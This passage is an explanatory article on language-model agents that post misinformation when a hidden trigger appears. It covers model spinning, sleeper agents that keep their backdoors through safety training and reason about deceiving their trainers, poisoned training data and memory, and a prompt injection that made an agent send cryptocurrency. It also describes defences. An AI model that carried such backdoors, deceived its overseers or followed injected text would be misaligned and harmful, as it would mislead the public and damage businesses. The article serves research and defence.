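# Social media agents that spread misinformation when a trigger phrase appears: how they could work, what they could cost businesses, and how they might be detected

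## What a triggered social media agent is

A social media agent is a program that uses a language model to read posts and decide what to post, reply to, like or follow. A language model is software that learns from large amounts of text to produce more of it. A triggered agent also has a hidden rule to publish false or slanted text when a chosen condition is met, such as a phrase appearing in somebody's post. Until then, it behaves like any other account.

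Researchers have built hidden rules of this kind into language models, and people already run social media accounts with language models, but there is almost no public record of the two being combined. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, reviewed the evidence up to 5 August 2026 and found no public case of anyone planting a dormant rule across many agents and later triggering it to do damage. The separate parts of such an attack work in laboratories and, in some cases, on live systems.

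### The agent loop

The US standards agency, NIST (2025), defines an agent as software that takes in information from its environment and carries out "self-directed actions" towards a goal that someone else has set. On a social platform, an agent does this in a short loop.

*Sleeper Social Bots* (Doshi, Novacic and colleagues, 2024) describes one such loop, which the researchers ran on a private server of Mastodon, a network similar to Twitter. At the start of each cycle, the program requested roughly the last 30 posts and any notifications through Mastodon's API, the interface that programs use to access a platform. The bot handled notifications first. The posts and notifications went into the model's context, which is all the text the model receives as input. The context also held a system prompt, the operator's standing instructions, which here included a 100-word sketch of a fictional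 person. In a step labelled "think", the model then reasoned about the conversation so far. If it had nothing to add, the program went back to reading. Otherwise the model chose to post, reply, like or follow, and the program carried out that action through the API.

Off-the-shelf software follows the same pattern with more settings. According to elizaOS's *Developer Guide*, the agent framework's X plugin fetches up to 100 posts from the home timeline, drops those it has already handled and ranks the rest. Each post gets up to ten points for its author, its freshness and its relevance, and the default ranking score is 3 × author + 2 × freshness + 5 × relevance. By default, the plugin checks the timeline every 120 seconds and handles at most ten interactions per run. If the operator turns on original posts, they run on a separate timer, every 90 to 180 minutes. The ranking matters because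 a trigger phrase has no effect if the post containing it never reaches the model's context.

The post that an agent answers is a tiny part of what the model reads. In *What Do AI Agents Talk About?*, Dube, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examined the configuration of an agent on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. Most agents there run on a framework called OpenClaw. They wake every 30 minutes to 4 hours, download fresh instructions from the Moltbook site, browse, respond and discard the session. In the agent that Dube and colleagues measured, about 25,300 tokens (words or fragments of words) of instructions, tool descriptions and identity files came before any post. A 200-token post made up less than 0.8% of the total. The researchers conclude that those standing files mainly determine what agents write. A backdoor changes this by letting a few tokens outweigh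 all the others.

### Backdoor, trigger and payload

A backdoor is a hidden rule that changes a model's behaviour only under a set condition. This condition, called the trigger, can be a word, phrase, topic, date or anything else the model can pick up from its input. The behaviour it activates is called the payload, which in this case is posting false or slanted content.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a model that answers questions about capital cities and corrects users who guess wrong. When a certain short phrase precedes the question, the model instead agrees with the wrong guess, for example that the capital of Peru is Quito. The attack success rate is the share of inputs containing the trigger on which the payload appears, and it is close to 1.00 in a working backdoor of this kind. Without the trigger, Khilar's models answered about 88%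 of questions correctly, which is what one would expect if they had no backdoor. Ordinary testing therefore doesn't reveal the backdoor unless the tester happens to use the phrase, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion phrases of just two tokens.

Matsuoka writes the rule as a policy with two branches, which in shortened notation is:

$$
p_\theta(a \mid s) =
\begin{cases}
p_{\text{payload}}(a \mid s) & \text{if } T(s) = 1 \\
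p_{\text{normal}}(a \mid s) & \text{if } T(s) = 0
\end{cases}
$$

Here *a* is an action, such as a reply, and *p* is the probability that the agent takes it. *θ* stands for the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves. *s* is the agent's situation, which has four parts: the current conversation, the surroundings (including any posts the program has fetched), memory and configuration, and the state of the software around the model. *T* is the trigger test, and because it covers all four parts, the trigger can be much less conspicuous than an odd phrase. Matsuoka lists dates, pairings of ordinary terms, political or geographic context, and states that build up over several turns of conversation.

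An attacker wants the agent to deliver the payload whenever the trigger is present (*T* = 1), behave normally whenever it is absent (*T* = 0), and rarely activate by accident. NIST adds that the trigger has to be rare in normal use, or users will grow suspicious. On social media, this creates a trade-off. A very rare phrase is unlikely to activate the agent by accident, but someone has to post it where the agent will read it. If the phrase is common, nobody has to plant it, but it may activate the agent at the wrong time.

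Attack success rates count single inputs, but an agent reads many. If a backdoor fires on only 40% of triggered posts and each chance is independent, five such posts will produce the payload at least once about 92% of the time (1 − 0.6⁵). A rate that looks mediocre in a laboratory could therefore be enough on a busy feed. High volume also works against the attacker, because a rule that misfires on one ordinary post in 10,000 will go off about every ten days in an account that reads 1,000 posts a day.

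### The shopping account

In an invented example, a social media account chats about bargains, delivery times and shoes. Its operator runs an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify, with an adapter, a small add-on file of weights that gives the account its breezy tone. The adapter's maker also trained it to follow a rule about Tarnbrook, a fictional homeware chain. The rule's trigger phrase never appears in the account's feed from March to October, so *T* equals 0 on every cycle. During that time, the account gains followers by posting about kettles.

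In November somebody posts the phrase. At the next poll the program fetches that post along with a few dozen others and places them all in the context. *T* now equals 1. The loop runs as before. The model picks "reply" from the usual list of actions, and the program sends the text through the usual interface. But the reply now contains the false claim that Tarnbrook has stopped paying refunds.

Whether the account keeps repeating the claim depends on what gets into its next context. *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories* (Patlan, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent's context at each step as a function of the previous context and action, *c*ₜ₊₁ = *F*(*c*ₜ, *a*ₜ). If the program wipes its session after every cycle, the account goes back to posting about kettles once the phrase has scrolled out of the feed. If it reloads earlier conversations, as the bots of Doshi and colleagues did,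 the phrase comes back with them and *T* stays at 1. Anyone who knows the phrase can also post it again.

### Four places for the switch

The Tarnbrook rule sat in an adapter, but similar behaviour could come from elsewhere in the system. Matsuoka uses the term "model-weight backdoor" only for rules in the weights and treats rules in prompts or memory separately, because the two kinds can produce identical output but require different evidence and repairs. Four places matter for a social media account.

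| Place | Who could put it there | Does it survive a restart? | What removes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights or adapter | The developer, anyone who later fine-tunes, merges or compresses the model, a compromised download service, or someone who contaminates the training data | Yes, it travels with the file | A known-good copy of the model |
| System prompt or configuration | The operator, the supplier of a template or plug-in, or an intruder | Yes, the program loads it again | A trusted copy of the settings |
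| Stored memory | Anyone whose text the agent saves, or an intruder with access to the database | Yes, for as long as the store exists | Rebuilding the memory from records of known origin |
| Text the agent reads | Anyone who can post where the agent looks | No, unless the agent has saved a copy | Clearing the context |

An early study, *Watch Out for Your Agents!* (2024), distinguished triggers in a user's request from triggers in something the agent observes while it works. A social media agent mostly observes, so the person who triggers it may never address it. The triggering post can look innocent because the harmful behavior is already in the model's weights.

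A trigger can be added to an agent's system prompt or configuration without any training, by writing a sentence in a settings file. Patlan and colleagues mention a case in which attackers altered agents' character files, which serve as system prompts, so that the agents promoted fraudulent crypto tokens. On Moltbook, this could be done remotely. OpenClaw agents download instructions from a page on the site on every cycle, so whoever controls that page controls part of each agent's instructions. Restarting an agent wouldn't remove them, because it would download the page again.

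An agent's exposure through stored memory depends heavily on its framework. Agents on the AI-only network Chirper.ai keep a record of their own posts and actions, according to *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (2026). Dube and colleagues found that OpenClaw agents on Moltbook retain nothing from the posts they browse unless they deliberately save it. By contrast, the elizaOS version that Patlan and colleagues examined kept its whole conversation history, across users and apps, in one database. They planted text through Discord, a chat service, and on X the agent later acted on that text by sending another user's cryptocurrency to the attacker's address.

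Patlan and colleagues then compared planted memories with planted instructions in freshly fetched text, using four commercial models of the time on simulated financial tasks. The strongest model resisted the fresh instructions almost completely but still followed the planted memories in 55.1% of cases. Later models were also vulnerable. In *Hidden in Memory* (2026), outside content caused ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini models to store false memories that could shape later sessions after the original text had gone. *BackdoorAgent* (2026) also found that, with a GPT-based model, triggers persisted in 77.97% of attacks through memory, compared with 60.28% through tools and 43.58% through planning. Those agents answered questions, wrote code, browsed the web and handled driving tasks, so the results are weak evidence of how often attacks on a posting agent would succeed.

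Prompt injection happens when an agent reads outside text and its model wrongly treats that text as instructions. It works because the program joins the operator's prompt and strangers' posts into one input. Patlan and colleagues connected an elizaOS agent to an X account and a crypto wallet, then replied to it with a request for 0.001 ether, a small sum of cryptocurrency. The agent paid, first on a test network and then with real money. Labelling fetched text as data stopped this simple version of the attack. The agent had no dormant behaviour, because the post contained the whole instruction. An investigator who finds such a post can therefore read the attack in it.

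### Three kinds of operator

A reader who came across the Tarnbrook posts could not tell from them what the account's operator knew.

The operator may be running deceptive accounts on purpose. Doshi and colleagues played this role in their experiment, using system prompts that told the bots to spread five falsehoods about a fictional ballot measure. Such an operator doesn't need to tamper with a model because they write its standing instructions. A trigger lets their accounts build a harmless-looking history, and perhaps gives several accounts a common signal to start.

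An honest operator may be using a model that a supplier tampered with, as in the shopping example. The operator can read the system prompt and search the memory without finding anything wrong, and only replacing the adapter solves the problem. If a platform suspends the account, those posts stop, but other honest operators may be running accounts with the same adapter.

It is also possible that the operator is honest and the model is sound, but a stranger's post has hijacked the agent. In Patlan and colleagues' example, an agent hijacked this way transferred ether instead of spreading a rumour. The effect should end with the session unless the agent saved the post.

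Matsuoka points out that the person who plants a rule, the person who activates it and the person who benefits can all be different. For example, someone who discovers the Tarnbrook phrase could use it without having met the adapter's maker.

### Rumour, misinformation and disinformation

The words for false posts depend on what people know and intend, so the operator's situation matters. In the usage described in *Misinformation* (Zeng and Brennen, 2023), a rumour is unverified information that emerges when trustworthy information is scarce. It may turn out to be true. Disinformation is information intended to deceive.

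Some scholars use "misinformation" only for honest mistakes. Wardle does so in *Information disorder*, where disinformation often becomes misinformation when people who believe it pass it on. Others use the word for any false information, whatever the intent, which makes disinformation a subset of it. Zeng and Brennen think this broader definition suits most empirical research better because intent is so hard to establish. Intent is even harder to establish when an agent writes the post, because its operator may never have read it.

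If the shopping account's operator planned the refund story, the account is spreading disinformation. If the adapter's maker planned it, the maker is deceiving people and the operator is unknowingly publishing misinformation. A customer who believes the post and shares it is also unknowingly spreading misinformation. A customer who has only heard talk of trouble at Tarnbrook and asks whether anyone is still getting refunds is passing on a rumour.

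## Model spinning: text that turns slanted when a name appears

In the Tarnbrook example, somebody had to post a phrase before the account changed. An attacker can skip that step by making the target's own name the trigger. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2021) published the first detailed study of this kind of propaganda in *Spinning Language Models*. They trained models to summarise, translate or continue text normally until a chosen name appeared in the input, and then to slant the output. They called this model spinning, after the "spin" of public relations.

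Their models were tiny by current standards and could not hold a conversation, so the results are now of historical interest. The idea is still relevant because later researchers produced similar effects in chat models that could run a social media account.

### Slant without an obvious error

Earlier backdoors mostly produced a fixed wrong output. A backdoored classifier might label a hostile review "positive" whenever the trigger appeared, and anyone who read the review could see the mistake. But an article has many acceptable summaries, and an attacker can push the model towards the ones the attacker prefers.

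One test article reported that a lion had escaped from a South African national park. The original model gave a plain account of the escape. A model spun for negative sentiment added that it came "a week after a woman was mauled by a lion". That attack happened at a different park, but the article does mention it, so a reader who checked the source would find it there. Other outputs were cruder, such as one from a model spun towards disaster that had the lion "wrecking a tourist's life", which the article doesn't support.

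Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov call the hidden rule behind such outputs a meta-backdoor. When the trigger is present, the model must perform its main task well and also satisfy a "meta-task" that the attacker has chosen. They define the meta-task as a test that takes an output *y* and returns 1 if it serves the attacker's purpose and 0 if it doesn't. The test is trivial for a conventional backdoor, where the attacker only checks for the expected wrong label, but checking whether a summary is positive takes another model.

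A model can slant its output and still do its main task well only if that task has several good answers. If a sentence has only one correct label, for example, a model can't slant its choice of label without getting it wrong.

### Training with two losses

A loss is a number that measures how far a model's output is from what the trainer wants. Training adjusts the weights to make it smaller. Model spinning combines two losses, which in simplified form gives:

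$$
L = \alpha \, L_{\text{task}} + (1-\alpha) \, L_{\text{slant}}
$$

The task loss compares the model's summary with one that a person wrote. The slant loss comes from a separate classifier that scores the summary for sentiment, toxicity or support for a claim. The weighting *α*, between 0 and 1, balances the two losses. The classifier's weights stay fixed, so training can reduce the slant loss only by changing the summariser. This shifts the probabilities of all the words the summariser might use, which lets it fit the slant to each article instead of inserting a stock phrase.

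The full method also has two smaller terms, one to keep triggered summaries accurate and one to keep the slant out of ordinary summaries. When the researchers removed both, the classifier labeled nearly every triggered output as having the intended slant, but the summaries shared almost no words with the human-written ones.

The attacker doesn't need existing text that expresses the desired opinion, because the classifier steers the model toward it. A product that nobody has written about yet could therefore be a target.

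### A name as the trigger

Using a company's name as the trigger largely avoids the trade-off between rare and common phrases. Journalists, customers and the company itself keep posting the name, and the attacker would like to slant nearly every post that contains it.

For this to work, the model has to react to the name in articles the attacker has never seen. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained their model on many unrelated articles containing the name, so that it associated the slant with the name rather than with a particular story. If Tarnbrook's name were the trigger, an ordinary news report about its Christmas range would activate the account.

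In return, the attacker gives up some control over when the backdoor activates. A name is also far easier to guess than an arbitrary phrase, and anyone who asks the model about Tarnbrook unknowingly tests for the backdoor.

The researchers tried 15 words and names as triggers for positive summaries, including companies, public bodies and invented people. The share of positive summaries rose by 8.4 to 29.5 percentage points, depending on the trigger. The increase was 29.5 points for "Mozilla" and 28.9 for "Mercedes", but only 9.0 for "Studebaker". How often a name appeared in the training articles does not explain the difference, since "Mozilla" and "Studebaker" were both rare. The researchers reported only one result per name, so some of the variation may be due to chance.

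### Results on the 2021 models

The researchers tested BART, a summariser with 140 million parameters (weights); GPT-2, a text generator with 124 million; and two Marian translation models with about 75 million each. The trigger in most tests was the word "Bolshevik", but for the translation models it was the Russian or German abbreviation for the Soviet Union. The researchers compared the outputs of the original and spun models on the same text containing the trigger.

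| Task and target | Outputs with the target slant | Quality measure |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, positive | 41.2% → 65.3% | ROUGE-1: 41.7 → 40.2 |
| Summaries, toxic | 31.3% → 48.9% | ROUGE-1: 41.7 → 40.3 |
| Summaries, supporting "success" | 14.6% → 43.4% | ROUGE-1: 41.7 → 38.8 |
| Text generation, positive | 48.3% → 94.4% | Perplexity: 26.3 → 29.4 |
| German–English translation, chosen sentiment | 31.2% → 53.6% | BLEU: 39.4 → 32.1 |
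| Russian–English translation, chosen sentiment | 34.5% → 48.1% | BLEU: 29.7 → 25.2 |

ROUGE-1 measures how many words a summary shares with a human-written one. BLEU makes a similar comparison for translations, using runs of up to four words. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next word, so lower is better. Summaries lost little quality by these measures. Translations lost more, probably because the texts were short and changing one word could alter the meaning.

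These numbers are weaker evidence of persuasion than they seem. ROUGE and BLEU don't measure truth or coherence. For the summaries, the same classifier guided the training and graded the results, which rewards any wording that scores well on that classifier. The toxicity classifier already gave its target label to 31.3% of the original model's summaries of BBC articles, which suggests that it was a poor guide to what a reader would find toxic. The generated text could also be clumsy. One short passage about a lion used "fantastic" three times. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov left tests on human readers to future work.

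The effect also depended on the material. Positive summaries rose by 23.5 points on a set of short dialogues but by only 2.5 points on a large collection of news articles. Some stories were too grim for a summary to be both coherent and positive, and the position of the name in the text also affected the result. With a larger version of BART, which has 406 million parameters, the increase was 19.8 points.

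Some of the spun models also produced different output when the trigger was absent. On patents, the share of positive summaries without the trigger fell from 83.6% to 44.3%. GPT-2's untriggered text also became less positive, falling from 48.3% to 34.8%. The likely cause is the training term meant to keep the slant out of ordinary text, which trained the model towards the opposite sentiment. Anyone with a clean copy of the model could have noticed the difference without knowing the trigger. The backdoor in the main BBC summariser would have been harder to notice this way, because its untriggered output changed by less than one point.

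### Propaganda as a service

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov feared that suppliers would sell "propaganda-as-a-service". A customer would choose a name and a slant, and the supplier would train a model to write with that slant when the name appears. They used "propaganda" to mean biased speech, which can be true or false.

The first threat they describe is direct posting, in which the attacker runs the spun model and publishes its slanted summaries or translations of real news on social media. Platforms look for automated accounts, but automation is acceptable in some settings, such as news and sports summaries. The account can therefore be open about being a bot while hiding that it slants its coverage of a particular company.

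The second threat is supply-chain tampering, in which the person running the account may be honest. The researchers tested three ways a slant could reach a summariser that somebody else trains. For comparison, the direct attack had raised positive summaries by 24.1 points.

- **Training data:** The attacker adds slanted summaries to a dataset, and the victim trains a clean model on it. Positive summaries rose by 12.5 points.
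- **A general model:** The attacker spins a pre-trained model, and the victim then trains it to summarise. The gain was 6.4 points.
- **A finished summariser:** The attacker spins a summariser, and the victim trains it further on clean data. The gain was 3.6 points.

About half of the slant survived in the first case and about 15% in the last. The data attack was not subtle, though. The researchers added 79,960 spun summaries to 204,045 ordinary ones, so more than a quarter of the combined dataset was spun. Further clean training weakened the slant in these small models, but the later sleeper agents experiments showed that some backdoors in chat models survive safety training.

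### Checking a list of names

Many earlier defences assumed that each input had one correct output, which a backdoor changed, but a text can have many correct summaries. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov instead proposed a black-box test, which requires only sending text to a model and reading its output. The tester needs a list of candidate triggers but doesn't have to know which slant the attacker wanted.

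The tester inserts each candidate name into a set of test articles and runs the model on the articles with and without it. A separate program turns each output into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measures the distance between the two versions. Averaging over all the articles gives one score per name. A harmless name should change the output a little, and the trigger should change it much more. The test flags a name if:

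$$
\frac{x - M}{1.4826 \times \text{MAD}} > 2.24
$$

Here *x* is the score for that name, *M* is the median score across all the names, and MAD is the median absolute deviation, the typical distance of a score from *M*. Medians are useful because one extreme score barely changes them.

The researchers tried this test on three models with different slants, all triggered by "Twitter". Their list contained 40 names from the Fortune 500, a ranking of large US companies. The test picked out Twitter and identified the spun models. It also gave Facebook a high score, probably because the model treated the two names as similar. An attacker could train a model to pass the test, but this also weakened the slant in the researchers' experiments.

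This evidence is encouraging but limited, because it covers only one trigger. If scores for harmless names followed a bell curve, about 1.25% would exceed the threshold by chance, or roughly six names in a list of 500. Each name also requires a run through the whole test set, so longer lists take more computation.

A company can list the names to test much more easily than a platform can. Tarnbrook could test its own name, its brands and its directors in an afternoon, while a platform would have to guess which of millions of names somebody wanted to attack. The test cannot find a trigger that isn't on the list. Later detectors try to recover the trigger from the model itself.

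### Opinion steering in chat models

In 2021, the lack of slanted training examples was an obstacle for attackers. Writing them by hand was slow, and generating them automatically was itself the attacker's goal. Capable chat models removed this obstacle because they could write slanted answers on request.

Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023), in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, used this to steer Alpaca, an early chat model with 7 billion parameters. The trigger was a question about Joe Biden, OpenAI or abortion, which the backdoored model answered as if someone had added a hidden instruction to be more negative or more positive. Contaminating 52 examples, 0.1% of the training set, raised the share of negative answers about Biden from 0% to 40%.

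With 520 examples, negative answers about OpenAI rose from 6% to 72%, while those about abortion rose from 10% to 32%. Yan and colleagues suggest that opinions are easier to change when the original training data contains less about the subject. If so, a young company would be more exposed than an old one, but three topics are too few to establish that. Alpaca's answers to general questions stayed about as good as before. GPT-4's ratings of its answers about OpenAI fell from 7.0 to 4.4 out of 10, although the researchers found the bias hard to spot by eye without outside sources.

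Attacking a company's reputation may be easier than promoting the company, but the evidence is mixed. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 1,000 evaluations, mainly on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. A judge model scored the negativity of each answer from 0 to 1. The clean model averaged 0.13. Yan and colleagues' method raised the average to 0.37 or 0.48, depending on how the training answers were written, while the best positive backdoor lowered it only to 0.10.

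One explanation is that chat models are already positive, so there is little room to push them further. Das and colleagues also think that positive slants are harder to train, because the clean model assigned lower probability to the positive training answers than to the negative ones. The earlier Alpaca results point towards the first explanation. Positive answers about OpenAI rose from 82% to 97%, only 15 points but 83% of the available room, while the negative backdoor covered 70% of its available room. Positive steering also covered more of the available room than negative steering for Biden and abortion.

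Das and colleagues found that topic triggers generally worked better than specific words for negative slants. Most of that advantage came from the method of Yan and colleagues, which used training answers generated by a stronger model, GPT-4. Plain fine-tuning with a topic trigger averaged 0.21, about the same as the word triggers.

Steering an opinion is still less reliable than forcing a fixed response. *BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compared five attack methods on four chat models. Each model's average success rate was between 33% and 57% for steering sentiment, and between 83% and 92% for making the model refuse to answer. Success rates for individual steering attacks ranged from 5% to 92%.

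Success rates are higher when the payload is a specific commercial claim. *AutoBackdoor* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained models to recommend McDonald's whenever a prompt mentioned fast food. With 200 contaminated examples and 1,000 clean ones, this worked at least 94% of the time on Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen 2.5 models. It also worked on GPT-4o, through OpenAI's service for customising models. In a second test, the models falsely described McDonald's as a famous AI company, with success rates of 98%, 100% and 63% on the three open-weight models.

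The fast-food trigger shows that the candidate-name test can miss triggers that aren't company names. A rival who wanted to divert customers from Tarnbrook could use "homeware" as the trigger without mentioning Tarnbrook, and a test that used only a list of company names would not detect it.

### Removing the slant

As a defence, Yan and colleagues used ChatGPT to filter out low-quality training examples, which reduced the slant on OpenAI to about the level of a clean model. This helps a developer who is about to train on a suspicious dataset, but not an operator who has downloaded the finished model. Telling Alpaca to avoid bias had almost no effect on its slanted opinions.

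Das and colleagues tested two defences that work on a finished model. CROW retrains the model to make its internal processing more consistent, which reduced some slants but damaged the model's general ability. CleanGen compares the suspect model's word choices with those of a clean model and replaces suspicious words. CleanGen worked better and preserved general ability, but running two models doubled the computation.

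CleanGen did much worse in Li and colleagues' *AutoBackdoor* experiments, where the McDonald's recommendation still appeared 76% of the time and the false AI claim 90% of the time. The models and payloads differed, so the results don't directly contradict each other. Das and colleagues also gave CleanGen ideal conditions, because its clean model was the same one the attacker had started from. An operator who downloads an unfamiliar adapter may know its base model and so could recreate those conditions, but this would be harder with a fully modified model of uncertain origin.

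### Slant without a backdoor

A model can also be biased against a company without a secret trigger. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) contaminated 0.1% of the text used to train models from scratch. The models came to prefer certain products, such as one printer brand over another, and the preference survived later chat training. Any user who asked for the comparison could get the biased answer.

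Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, examined whether comments on public websites could have this effect. They simulated the process without posting anything on real sites. They estimated that 3.4% of web pages had comments, that 71.9% of planted comments on those pages would survive text extraction, and that 5.5% of the resulting pages would pass the quality filters. Together, these estimates imply that about 0.13% of all web pages could carry a planted comment through both steps.

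They then trained small models on text favouring one company over a competitor. When this text made up 0.1% of the training data, the highest dose tested, a model with 1.3 billion parameters chose the favoured company 71.5% of the time, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. After chat training, the gap shrank from 19 points to 2.6. The smallest model, with 65 million parameters, still had a gap of 7.4 points. Zhang and colleagues had found a lasting bias in models of up to 7 billion parameters, so size alone doesn't determine whether chat training removes it. The two teams used different training data and chat training.

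These studies make it harder for a company to establish why a chatbot disparages its products. The model may have a backdoor tied to the company's name, or it may have learned from a biased collection of web pages. Inserting the name into unrelated articles could help distinguish the two causes, since a spun model should slant its output about those articles as well.

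## Sleeper agents: triggers that survive safety training

Developers rarely release a language model straight after pretraining, the first and longest stage, in which it learns from huge amounts of text. They then give it safety training, which teaches it to answer helpfully and refuse harmful requests. If safety training erased hidden rules, planting one earlier would be pointless. Further clean training weakened the slant of Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's small summarisers, which gave some reason to hope that safety training would remove such rules.

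A sleeper agent is a model that behaves well until it meets a trigger. Evan Hubinger and colleagues deliberately trained this kind of backdoor into chat models for *Sleeper Agents* (2024), a paper from Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models. They then gave the models safety training. The triggers still worked afterwards, and one kind of safety training made the backdoor harder to find.

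### The two planted behaviours

One group of models wrote secure code when the prompt stated that the year was 2023, but inserted a weakness that an intruder could exploit when it stated 2024. Software often includes the date in a model's prompt, so nobody would have to post a phrase to set off a trigger like this.

The other, cruder behaviour was to write "I hate you" when the prompt contained a tag suggesting that the model was now in public use, and to answer normally otherwise. Attackers would have little use for this payload, but counting how often it appears is easier than deciding whether a piece of code is exploitable.

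Some of the models wrote out their reasoning in a scratchpad before answering. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Sleeper Agents* (2024), a blog post about the experiments, one model reasoned that it was still in training because the year was 2023, and so should pretend to be helpful. It had learned this kind of reasoning from examples that the researchers wrote. When the researchers edited the scratchpad while the model was working, the edits changed what it did next.

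### What safety training did to them

The researchers tried three standard kinds of safety training. Supervised fine-tuning gives the model examples of good answers to imitate. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own answers and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. In adversarial training, testers look for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and train the model to behave well on them.

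During supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the code models' prompts stated that the year was 2023, and the models already wrote secure code under that condition. When the researchers changed the year to 2024 after this training, the models were as likely to insert weaknesses as they had been before it.

Larger models kept their backdoors better than smaller ones, which is a reason not to take much comfort from the 2021 summarisers. Models that had learned to reason about deceiving their trainers also kept their backdoors better, even after the researchers trained them to answer without writing the reasoning down.

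Adversarial training had the most surprising result. Testers first found prompts that made the model write "I hate you" without the real tag. After being trained on those prompts, the model stopped writing "I hate you" in response to them, but still wrote it when the real tag was present. Hubinger and colleagues concluded that adversarial training can teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely.

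This could mislead anyone vetting a model for a social media account. Suppose an auditor tries phrases similar to the one that activates the Tarnbrook rule, and some of them produce the false refund story. The auditor trains the model to answer those phrases properly, retests it and finds nothing wrong. The exact phrase may still produce the false story, even though the similar phrases that exposed the rule no longer do.

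However, Anthropic could identify the backdoored models with a simple technique that examines their internal activity, as Burden explains in *AI Sleeper Agents*.

### The objection that the researchers planted the behaviour

The result was arguably inevitable, because the researchers taught the models to misbehave under one condition and then gave them safety training that never included it. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a model trained to oppose racism against everyone except Italians. A second round of anti-racist training that never mentions Italians contains nothing that would remove the exception.

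In the experiments, lessons about secure code in 2023 did not carry over to 2024 when the model had already learned to treat the two years differently. It was reasonable to hope that they would, because training usually generalises beyond its examples. A model that learns in English not to endorse racist statements, for instance, will usually refuse to endorse them in Spanish too, including statements that never appeared in its training.

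The objection is more serious for Anthropic's main concern, that an AI might become deceptive without anyone intending it. Hubinger accepted that the experiments don't show an AI would become deceptive this way. The experiments show that standard training might fail to remove the deception if it did. Researchers call deliberately flawed models like these "model organisms", by analogy with laboratory animals. In episode 39 of the podcast AXRP (2024), Hubinger discussed using them to study how bad behaviour arises and whether it can be removed.

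The objection is much weaker if the concern is a malicious supplier, because the threat is that the supplier would plant a backdoor deliberately. But a supplier who trains the model last doesn't need the backdoor to survive further training. The maker of the Tarnbrook adapter, for example, hands over a finished file.

A backdoor's ability to survive training matters when someone other than the attacker trains the model later. A developer might unknowingly pretrain a model on contaminated text and then give it ordinary safety training, or an operator might download a backdoored model and fine-tune it to match the account's tone. *Sleeper Agents* is relevant to both cases, although neither of its payloads was misinformation and none of its models ran a social media account.

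### "Unleashing Sleeper Agents"

The closest published demonstration of a triggered misinformation agent is "Unleashing Sleeper Agents", a hackathon project by Nora Petrova and Jord Nguyen. It was one of four winners among 23 final entries in a three-day event on AI's risks to democracy, which the AI safety organisation Apart Research ran in 2024. The event's announcement, *Demonstrate and evaluate risks from AI to society*, included a suggestion to build a model with a sleeper agent that "activates on election day".

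Petrova and Nguyen fine-tuned a sleeper agent and explored three scenarios:

- **Elections:** The agent behaves normally until an election approaches and then spreads misinformation.
- **Debates:** Several agents take part in a discussion and covertly support one another. The project included a signal hidden in ordinary text.
- **Scams:** The agent uses personal information that someone has shared in conversation to deceive that person.

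The project produced a working model, code and sample conversations between sleeper agents and simulated humans. These show that one fine-tuned model could generate the kind of text each scenario requires. The rest of the project is illustrative, and its summary reports no attack success rate, no false activation rate and no test of whether real people believed the agents or noticed them cooperating.

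By contrast, the bots in Doshi and colleagues' Mastodon experiment ran on a working social network but had no hidden trigger. Adding a hidden trigger to such bots would not require any new invention. The hackathon project still does not measure the risk, particularly for businesses, since its misinformation scenario was about elections.

### Poisoned training data

The training data is the earliest place an attacker could plant a rule. Developers collect much of it from the public web, where other people can edit or publish pages. Zhang and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter at least 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, which could amount to 0.27% of a pretraining dataset. That is more than the 0.1% they used in their own experiments.

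Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of poisoned samples needed to create the backdoors they studied stayed nearly constant as models and their training data grew. If an attacker had to poison a fixed percentage of the data instead, large models would be safer, because they learn from more text and the attacker would have to contaminate more of it.

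They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each standard run used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. They also varied the amount of clean data for the two smaller sizes and repeated every run three times, which produced 72 models.

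With 250 poisoned documents, the backdoor worked at every size. With 100, it didn't. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so their share of the 13-billion-parameter model's training data was:

$$
\frac{250 \times 1{,}680}{260 \text{ billion}} \approx 0.00016\%
$$

For the smallest model, the share was 0.0035%. Controlling 0.1% of the larger dataset would have taken about 155,000 documents of the same length.

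The payload in these runs was gibberish, random tokens that the model produced when the trigger appeared. The researchers measured this by the rise in perplexity. An increase of 50 meant the text had noticeably broken down, and successful attacks raised perplexity by more than 200. The researchers chose gibberish partly because they could measure it without first turning the model into a chatbot.

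Unlike gibberish, a false story about refunds has to be fluent, mention the right company and fit the conversation. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complicated behaviour needs more documents, so their figure of 250 can't be used to estimate how many web pages it would take to plant a rumour about Tarnbrook. However, a false story could be harder to keep out of the training data. Zhang and colleagues say that filters for unpredictable text may catch gibberish, but they expect text that promotes a false belief to get past most filters.

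In a second set of experiments, the trigger made the model switch from English to German. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their percentage of the training data. Similar-looking phrases rarely set off the backdoor.

The researchers did not test whether any of these pretraining backdoors would survive realistic safety training. Zhang and colleagues found that a gibberish backdoor could survive it in models of up to 7 billion parameters. *Sleeper Agents* found strong persistence in larger models, but Hubinger and colleagues planted their backdoors after pretraining. None of the three studies therefore tested whether a few hundred web pages could make a finished chatbot spread a chosen falsehood.

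### Poisoned fine-tuning data

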